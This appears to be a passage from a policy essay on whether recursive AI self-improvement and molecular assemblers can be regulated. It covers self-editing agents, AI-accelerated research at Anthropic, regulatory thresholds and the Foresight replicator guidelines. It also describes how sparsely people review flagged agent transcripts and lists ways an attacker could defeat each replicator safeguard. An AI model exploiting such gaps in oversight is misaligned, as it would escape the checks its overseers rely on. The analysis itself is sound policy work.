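#### Decentralised defences

The Foresight Institute, which sponsored the assembler guidelines, has a more developed plan for protection without a central authority. Peterson and colleagues compare three ways to watch for hidden weapons work:

- **Surveillance from above** gives officials the information and tends to lead to abuse.
- **Mutual surveillance** lets citizens watch officials too, which could limit abuse but would destroy privacy.
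- **Automatic monitoring** by a decentralised network reveals nothing to any person unless it detects something that people agreed in advance to look for.

They prefer automatic monitoring, though they expect it to be difficult. An early American attempt, a National Security Agency system called ThinThread, encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

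Automatic monitoring would need computers that attackers cannot break into. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat computer security as a precondition for safety from both nanotechnology and AGI. They would let secure systems grow alongside insecure ones until the secure systems could take over, as personal computers displaced mainframes. They also compare this transition to earthquake codes, under which owners strengthen old buildings gradually, during other renovations. When they wrote in 2017, several promising projects existed, but none was widely used and funding was low.

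Peterson and colleagues think that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state, and that preventing attacks with advanced nanotechnology would take a similar amount. Their plan would still require this monitoring, but it would change who sees the information and when.

#### Secret and reckless developers

Opponents also expect restriction to change who develops the technology. Goertzel and Pitt argue that a widely violated ban could be worse than no ban. AGI research would move from cooperative countries to "rogue nations", which would slow it somewhat but make the first AGI less likely to come from people who cared about ethics. Bostrom adds that a ban that exempted national security could move AI into the military, where the public would have less oversight and a coup might become easier. If chips and algorithms kept improving during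 a pause, ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI that was more dangerous than steady progress.

Supporters of restriction can answer that a reckless state would still need specialised chips to train the most advanced AI, so a strict limit on chips would slow it as well. This reply will weaken if developers learn to train such AI with far fewer chips. A limit on chips would also do little to stop an assembler that anyone could make from common materials.

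They can also question how much openness protects people. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, developers cannot take them back, and the strangers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Many readers can find an error in ordinary code, but they cannot find a bad goal by reading billions of weights. Peterson and colleagues' own example supports this doubt. The Stuxnet virus was among the most sophisticated malicious programs ever made, but much less capable attackers reused its methods once they became public. Terrorists' lack of skill may stop protecting people if somebody else does the difficult part and publishes it, or if AI supplies the skill.

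The absence of restriction does not keep power dispersed either. Goertzel observed in 2015 that Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress in AI, and he saw OpenCog as a maverick attempt to move the centre of development away from such companies. In 2026 a few large companies still build the most capable systems. Some restrictions, such as Buterin's emergency limit on computing, also give nobody a special exemption.

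The argument from power is therefore strongest against a secret project, an AI guardian or a ban that exempts armies, and weaker against rules that apply equally to everyone and whose enforcement the public can inspect.

### Whether rivals would stop

A country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind. Goertzel and Pitt predicted that if one nation slowed its AI research, others would accelerate theirs to gain the economic advantage. They expected this acceleration to become almost unstoppable after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinced the public and politicians that human-level AI was close. The technology would advance while diplomats were still negotiating, and a country that broke an agreement would be harder to catch than one testing nuclear weapons.

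The Trump administration has made this argument the basis of American policy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety and committed the government to American dominance in AI. The next month, Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) says the United States and its allies must win the AI race, as they won the space race. The administration expects the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It considers AI too important to smother in bureaucracy this early. The plan proposes removing rules that hinder developers, building data centres and power supplies faster, exporting American AI to allies, and encouraging models whose weights anyone can download.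 It presents faster development as a benefit to workers and science as well as a defence against China.

Trump kept to this position in September 2026, when some of the industry's leaders were urging caution. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*; Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The accord he signed with AI companies that week was voluntary.

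The administration is right that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone. Even the MIRI team, which wants a global ban, expects that a Chinese company would soon catch up. But the treaty it proposes would bind both countries, so the important question is whether China would stop if the United States did too.

Whether a government prefers restraint to racing depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose, for illustration, that it values winning at 100, restraint by both sides at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 90 if that chance is 10%, which is better than restraint, but only 50 if the chance is 50%, which is worse.

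But if the rival races, racing too gives an even chance of victory and is worth 60 × (1 − *q*), while holding back is worth only 20 × (1 − *q*). Racing is then better however great the danger is, unless one side's restraint would reduce that danger. Two governments that both feared a catastrophe could therefore race because neither trusted the other. Inspections could solve that problem, but they would not help if either government thought the danger was small. The administration's emphasis on winning suggests that it thinks so.

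Bostrom thinks a limited agreement might be possible if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous AI was about to appear. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that their biggest AI centres were idle. But he warns that one side might cheat, or accuse the other of cheating, and that campaigning for a pause could intensify the race by drawing attention to how much AI matters. Still, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety. This is far short of a pause, but it shows that the two governments will discuss the subject.

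The administration, too, supports some restrictions. Its action plan calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced AI chips, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The export controls make sense only if denying chips to a rival slows it down. If the controls do slow a rival, the United States has some way to delay Chinese AI while slowing its own, and the claim that nothing can stop a rival is too strong.

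## Whether self-modifying AI can be told apart from permitted AI

Every restriction on self-modifying AI, from a voluntary promise to a worldwide treaty, requires someone to decide which systems it covers. A regulator could look at whether a program changes itself, how much computing went into training it, how capable and independent it is, or how much AI research it can do. These tests give very different results for systems that companies already run.

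### Programs that change themselves

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three ways a program can change itself. Self-modification does not make the program better at anything, and companies use it to hide how their software works. Self-improvement does make the program better, but the gains soon run out. With recursive self-improvement, the gains might continue or even grow.

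Yampolskiy's example of self-improvement is a program that makes other programs faster. If programmers run it on its own code, the first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. Adding memory to a system does not count as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself, but a system that invented a faster kind of memory might qualify.

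By 2015, self-modifying and self-improving programs were common, but Yampolskiy knew of none that improved themselves recursively. A law against self-modifying AI would therefore cover much harmless software. The dangerous kind differs mainly in that its improvements build on one another, and an inspector may not be able to tell this from the code. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a particular property, such as great intelligence. Yampolskiy raised the theorem as an obstacle for an AI searching for better versions of itself, but a government inspector would face it too.

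Inspectors can still run a particular program and test it, but they may have trouble deciding whether a new version is an improvement. If the new version plays better chess but worse poker, the answer depends on which game matters more.

Yampolskiy also distinguished direct improvement, in which a system makes all the changes itself, from indirect improvement by a team of people and AI or a team of several AI systems. He was reluctant to call the work of a human-AI team self-improvement, because the team's scientists stay the same.

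Drexler gave the indirect route much more weight in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI research consists of tasks such as designing, training and testing models, which companies can automate one at a time with separate AI systems. AI could then improve faster and faster without any system altering itself. Drexler found this fairly reassuring, since companies could automate research without building a single powerful agent. But it would make a regulator's job harder, because the regulator would have to inspect how an entire company works.

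### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the self-editing agent in detail. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the agent tests each change instead.

They started with one simple coding agent, which combined a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The program then repeated these steps 80 times:

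1. Choose an agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have that agent study the records of its own tests and propose a new feature.
3. Have it write the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A run took about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves ways to view and edit parts of a file, to attempt a problem several times, and to have another model pick the best attempt.

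Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its gains tapered off quickly. This comparison is the best evidence that the process was partly recursive. It suggests that as agents became better at programming, they also became better at reprogramming themselves.

The agents could not change the weights of the model they used, or the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Any capable programming assistant might write itself a small tool in the middle of a job, so a ban on self-modification could cover ordinary products.

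A limit on training compute would have the opposite fault. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their original agent, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems. The same model solved 59.5% in the best self-edited agent. The model had no further training, so the limit would have missed the whole gain.

### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves other programs but does not change its own code. A language model alters some of the better programs in a collection, and an evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to write the instructions and supply a starting program and the evaluator.

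*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists several uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and multiplying matrices faster. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one matrix multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini had slightly sped up its own training, although no program had edited itself.

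A 1% saving is useful at Google's scale, but it is far from runaway improvement. If each generation of models cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. But the savings might grow. Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. Engineers have already optimised the code used in real training runs, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely.

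AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic way to score every attempt. Programmers can easily write code to measure a program's speed, but it would be much harder to write code to assess whether a research question is worth pursuing.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does everything. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

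Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the index is too high. Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster the research is going, because AI might be leading the easiest quarter of it.

Other measures from Anthropic have similar weaknesses. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. As Tom's Hardware points out, the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In another Anthropic study, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic chose the 129 moments it tested because the researcher's decision left room for improvement.

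OpenAI (2026) announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

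Human attention has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as well. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents overtook employees in total hours worked in March 2026, but they spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Without that wait, a session could take as little as a fifth of the time, which adds to the temptation to remove the supervisor.

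#### Whether AI research is speeding up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research fully on its own, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

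The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks and which models it includes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the estimate with earlier ones from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models.

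| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Infobae |
| METR, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times | Lorica |

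The lower figures are worth taking seriously. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and METR may be comparing recent progress with an unusually slow period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

METR's main figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. A regulator without access to unreleased models might therefore miss the acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that the public evidence comes almost entirely from companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that extreme self-improvement may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

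Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for progress to double. She treats AI capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose that more compute and better methods normally contribute one unit of growth each. For total growth to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast.

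Better methods depend on researchers' work and on experiments, which need computing power. If work and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much work is needed at the start of the acceleration. She raises this to about ten times for late 2026, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees gave a similar figure of about 12 times in informal polls, though METR considers their answers very weak evidence.

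If Cotra is roughly right, a limit on how much AI helps each researcher would take effect long before a limit on the overall pace of progress.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

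In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports her view, but its range includes speed-ups too small to meet the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

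Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, AI reaches the "high" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, or if OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost.

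A company would probably reach OpenAI's assistant threshold first and full automation last. One extra engineer for each researcher roughly doubles the workforce, whereas by Cotra's reasoning, doubling the pace of progress takes several times as much work.

Thresholds based on pace are slow to apply, because it takes months of results to establish that the pace has changed. A company that needed a year to confirm a doubling would already have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Evaluators can test a model's abilities sooner, but a test for full automation could miss a large acceleration that comes from AI assistants. METR's May 2026 review criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. METR also thought the report relied too much on a small, insufficiently detailed staff survey.

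Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A law that used one of these thresholds would therefore need outside inspectors, because even a company acting in good faith could misjudge its own work.

IFP, an American think tank, suggests that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into new applications of AI or into making automated research safer. Inspectors could probably check for a specific activity, such as an AI starting large training runs without approval, more easily than they could measure a company's overall pace.

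### Five systems under four rules

How well these approaches work becomes clearer if one applies them to particular systems. The table uses four simplified rules:

- **Self-modification ban:** no AI may change its own code, weights or goals.
- **Compute limit:** nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the general limit in the MIRI draft treaty.
- **Aguirre's test:** no AI may combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.
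- **Research threshold:** no AI may be able to do all the work of an AI research team without people.

| System | Self-modification ban | Compute limit | Aguirre's test | Research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with fixed weights | Legal | Illegal if its training exceeds the limit | Legal | Legal, unless the model could do the research when given tools |
| Agent that edits its own code | Illegal | Legal if the model inside it is legal | Legal if it only writes software | Legal at the level of the Darwin Gödel Machine |
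| Program that speeds up model training | Legal if it edits only other programs | Legal if the model inside it is legal | Legal | Legal |
| Laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the research | Legal | Illegal if it trains models above the limit | Legal while people direct the work | Legal |
| AI that trains its successor unaided | Possibly legal, because the successor is a separate model | Legal if the successor is small enough | Illegal, unless it can do little besides AI research | Illegal |

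Most supporters of the policy would presumably want to allow the chatbot and the program that speeds up training, and to forbid the AI that trains its successor. They might allow the self-editing agent under supervision. They would probably disagree about the laboratory.

The self-modification ban does worst by that standard. It would forbid an experiment like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues ran in an isolated environment with a fixed model, yet it might allow an AI to design and train a far more capable replacement. Legislators could prevent this by treating a successor as part of the same system. But then they would have to decide how much an AI may help build a successor, since AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's programming assistants already help produce new models.

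The compute limit is too strict for large models and too lenient for small ones. It would prohibit many large chatbots because of how much compute their training used, even if they never did any research. It would allow a small model to train a small successor, and better training methods will make small models more capable. Its great advantage is that a developer can tell before training starts whether a model would exceed the limit.

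Aguirre's test classifies the harmless systems better. But an AI that excels at AI research and can do little else might not count as general under the test, even though it could build a successor that did.

Autonomy is also hard to define when people supervise large numbers of agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A company could truthfully say that people supervised its AI even if they saw only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. A law would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as whether to start a large training run.

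The research threshold is the only one of the four that directly targets recursive self-improvement. But a threshold set at full automation would probably take effect too late, because METR's findings suggest that progress can double while people still do much of the work. One set at doubled progress would take effect earlier, but it might already apply to Anthropic and could restrict many assistants that are individually harmless.

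A combination of rules would work better than any single one. Regulators could use training compute to decide which developers to inspect, then decide what those developers may do based on how well their AI can do research and how much it has measurably sped up AI development. The inspectors would need to see unreleased models and internal records. They could easily tell an ordinary chatbot from an AI that trains its successor unaided.

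The evidence provides no natural cut-off for laboratories between those extremes, so governments would have to decide how much acceleration to accept. They would have to decide quickly, because Claude's share of AI-led research at Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months, and many legislatures take longer than that to pass a law.

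## Whether molecular assemblers can be told apart from permitted nanotechnology and biology

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so a regulator would have to define the forbidden machine from proposed designs. Those designs have changed a lot since 1986, and chemists have never agreed that the machine could work. Nature is also full of microscopic things that copy themselves, most of them harmless or useful.

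### From assemblers to nanofactories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined assemblers that could build almost anything. To show how fast they might multiply, he described one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them. If they did not run out of raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

Energy would also limit replicators. Robert Freitas made a first attempt to calculate these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). He estimated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need roughly 20 months to consume the living world ("ecophagy"). Faster ones would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner but have less time to respond.

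*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists five capabilities that a runaway replicator would have to combine. It would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own instructions and a computer to read them, break down whatever chemicals it found, and build copies of itself from the products. A machine in a factory needs only some of these.

Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that useful production needs no free-living replicators. In a nanofactory, tiny fixed machines would join molecules into small blocks, and larger machines would join the blocks into bigger parts, until the product was large enough to hold. Output could still grow exponentially, because one factory could make another. The Foresight Institute adopted this argument in its 2004 guidelines, which compare a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled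 from its socket.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of "grey goo", the popular name for runaway replicators, had diverted attention from research strategy and competition between countries. By the time of a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making organisation, he was calling his proposal "atomically precise manufacturing". By then, "nanotechnology" largely referred to unrelated work on materials and small devices, so a law against nanotechnology would mostly affect products such as sunscreen.

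### Testing the line

A rule based on the factory argument would permit machines that work only inside a factory and forbid machines that can copy themselves outside one. Inspectors would need a definition of the forbidden machine to apply this rule. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the machinery to build a device like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to interpret them.

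That definition correctly leaves out sunscreen particles, carbon nanotubes and computer chips. The nanofactory is harder to classify because it could make another nanofactory. If the owner stored the plans in the factory's memory, it would contain both the machinery and the instructions, and would count as an autonomous replicator even though it could not leave the desk. It would no longer count once the owner deleted the file, so inspectors would have to police whether owners download the plans.

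The definition also classifies some biology oddly. A yeast cell fully meets it, so a law based on it would need an exemption for baking and brewing. Viruses would not be covered, because they use the machinery of the cells they infect, even though they have killed many millions of people.

A better test is whether something can copy itself using only materials and energy found in nature. This test permits the nanofactory, whatever is in its memory, and forbids the free-roaming assembler. It also permits exponential assembly, a proposal in which one robotic arm builds a second on a facing surface, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that these arms would need ready-made parts, outside power and control signals from a computer, so they could not spread.

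Legislators would still have to exempt existing life and decide how far somebody could alter an organism before it lost the exemption. Inspectors could not release a machine to see whether it spread, so they would have to judge it from its design. They would also have to ask how easily somebody could add the capabilities it lacked for spreading. A nanofactory would need at least the ability to move and to digest natural materials. Bacteria can already do both, but adding these abilities to a nanofactory would take substantial engineering.

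### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought assemblers were physically impossible. If he was right, a ban on them would give up little. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about whether assemblers are possible.

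Smalley had argued in a 2001 publication that an assembler handling individual atoms would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, don't need fingers either.

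Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He also said that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, so an assembler using enzymes could make only roughly what living things can. If Drexler had in mind an equally versatile chemistry that works without water, Smalley said, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

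Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, whereas in a liquid they meet by random motion. Because molecules would meet only where the machine placed them, most unwanted reactions would not occur. He expected well-chosen reactions to run at around a million steps a second, as reliably as the switching in a computer. If one reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else.

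In his last letter, Smalley compared pushing molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He agreed that the molecules would react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He thought the list of reactions that would work was probably very short. He ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children, because nearly half of the best school essays Smalley had read for a recent talk assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

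Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents, and industry grows silicon crystals without water. But Smalley's question about the list of reactions was a good one, because an assembler needs enough reliable reactions to build all of its own parts. Drexler replied that engineers should choose reactions that work, without showing that enough of them exist.

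The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) came closest to an official verdict on whether factories could build complex objects molecule by molecule. The council, which advises the American government, held a workshop of experts on the question in 2005. Its committee found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated and nobody could reliably predict such factories' range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory, so it did not endorse Smalley's claim that such factories were impossible.

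The committee also could not find a "bright line" between self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place on their own, and more complex manufacturing. Bacterial ribosomes, for example, can assemble themselves from their parts in a test tube, but other ribosomes have to make those parts first. In 2006, the committee already thought the distinctions between nanotechnology and biotechnology, and between living and non-living materials, were fading. A ban on building things from molecules up would therefore cover much ordinary chemistry and biology.

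### What people have built

Researchers can now move individual atoms, fold DNA into chosen shapes and make molecules with moving parts. They often move atoms with a scanning probe, a needle whose tip can be a single atom wide.

| Year | Achievement | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | IBM physicists spelled "IBM" by moving xenon atoms | 35 atoms, near absolute zero |
| 2003 | A Japanese group removed and replaced silicon atoms by mechanical force | One atom at a time, at about −195°C |
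| 2006 | Paul Rothemund folded DNA into chosen shapes | About 100 nanometres across, with billions of copies in a batch |
| 2013 | David Leigh's group made a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order | Three amino acids, at about 12 hours each |
| 2016 | A Dutch group stored data in the positions of missing chlorine atoms | About 8,000 bits, at −196°C |
| 2018 | A German group steered a robotic arm made of DNA with electric fields | An arm of 25 nanometres on a 55-nanometre base |
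| 2022 | An Australian group built a circuit by placing phosphorus in silicon with atomic precision | Ten tiny clusters of atoms |
| 2023 | An American group made DNA robots that copy themselves | About 100 nanometres across, using DNA strands that the researchers supplied |

The 2023 robots copy themselves, as an assembler would, but they join ready-made strands and could not function outside the laboratory. Leigh's machine builds a molecule piece by piece, but a ribosome in a bacterium adds about 20 amino acids a second, more than 800,000 times as fast. The scanning probes place atoms precisely, but mostly on specially prepared flat surfaces. None of these machines can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals.

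Speed and accuracy also fall far short of what an assembler would need. Suppose a copy of an assembler contains a million atoms and each takes one step to place. At one step a minute, making the copy would take almost two years. At Drexler's million steps a second, it would take one second. If one step in 10,000 went wrong, practically no copy would be free of errors. Even with one error in a million steps, only 37% of copies would be perfect. The National Research Council noted that manufacturers and living things handle such errors by sorting, purifying and correcting parts along the way, and an assembler would have to do the same.

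#### What AI has changed

AI has made protein engineering, one possible route to molecular machines, much faster. Drexler's 2003 letter listed it among the fields moving towards molecular manufacturing. In 2024, David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer and predicting their shapes. Baker's group has since used AI to design working enzymes not found in nature. AI has also been used to search for new materials, and in 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of about 380,000 stable new crystals.

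AI can predict a crystal without showing how to make it, and designed proteins mostly work in water. AI has therefore made the most progress in the kind of chemistry that Smalley accepted. A dry nanofactory still needs tools that nobody can build yet, and better design software cannot test those tools.

Nobody regularly surveys experts about assemblers as they do about AI, so it is hard to say how far AI has changed expert estimates. Older forecasts were either vague or conditional. In 2006, Jacobstein thought that molecular manufacturing systems might take more than a decade to develop and mature. The National Research Council calculated that factories would print patterns at the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the smallest feature halved every five years, but it warned that many unpredictable factors would affect this. The clearest change is among people who, like the MIRI team, think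 superintelligence might invent advanced nanotechnology, but their forecast is mainly about AI and does not depend on recent laboratory results.

### The Foresight guidelines

The most detailed attempt to write rules for assemblers began in February 1999, when Drexler and about a dozen others held a workshop in Monterey, California. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the idea to safeguards in Drexler's 1986 book and to a later suggestion that developers agree on standards for safe designs and tests. The Foresight Institute published version 3.7 of the guidelines in 2000. Its central rule, which Kurzweil cited, is against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

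The guidelines recommend several design features to enforce that rule. The last column of the table gives an obvious way to defeat each one.

| Feature | What it is meant to prevent | Weakness against deliberate abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature | Spread beyond the places where people supply it | An attacker could supply it or redesign the machine |
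| Dependence on broadcast instructions | Copying after the transmitter is switched off | An attacker could use another transmitter or store the instructions in the machine |
| Control signals that run through the whole device | Parts working on their own | An attacker could give the parts separate controls |
| A termination date | Machines running indefinitely | An attacker could remove the date |
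| An encrypted blueprint that any copying error would scramble | Mutation and evolution | An attacker could write a new blueprint |

These features would protect well against accidents. A bacterium with a copying error may survive and pass the error on, but a machine whose blueprint had turned into random data could build nothing. Combining several features would be safer than relying on one, because all of them would have to fail before an accident could happen. Jacobstein cites Freitas and Ralph Merkle's list of 137 design properties of replicators, any of which might give engineers a place to add a control.

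The guidelines would also have developers keep records that make replicators traceable, protect their designs from theft, and share the ability to build molecular manufacturing systems only with people who had agreed to the rules. Products would remain freely available unless they threatened global security. Bill Joy, who took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000, suggested using insurance to give developers a financial reason to comply.

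The Foresight Institute tightened the rules in 2004. It asked developers to use no self-replicating machines in manufacturing, and to avoid them elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances. Developers would score themselves from 0 to 5 on each of eight professional guidelines. A developer who scored 0 on both guidelines about avoiding replicators and 5 on the rest would still get 30 out of 40. Jacobstein's 2006 draft left more room for replicators that depend on outside support, which he thought might be useful in medicine or environmental monitoring.

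Jacobstein admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that could survive in nature. He thought defence might therefore require a system like an immune system to detect and deactivate hostile replicators. He accepted that attackers might turn this system against what it was meant to protect, which had been Joy's objection to Drexler's shield. The system might also need replicators to respond fast enough, in which case the rules would have to permit some of the machines that people most want to restrict.

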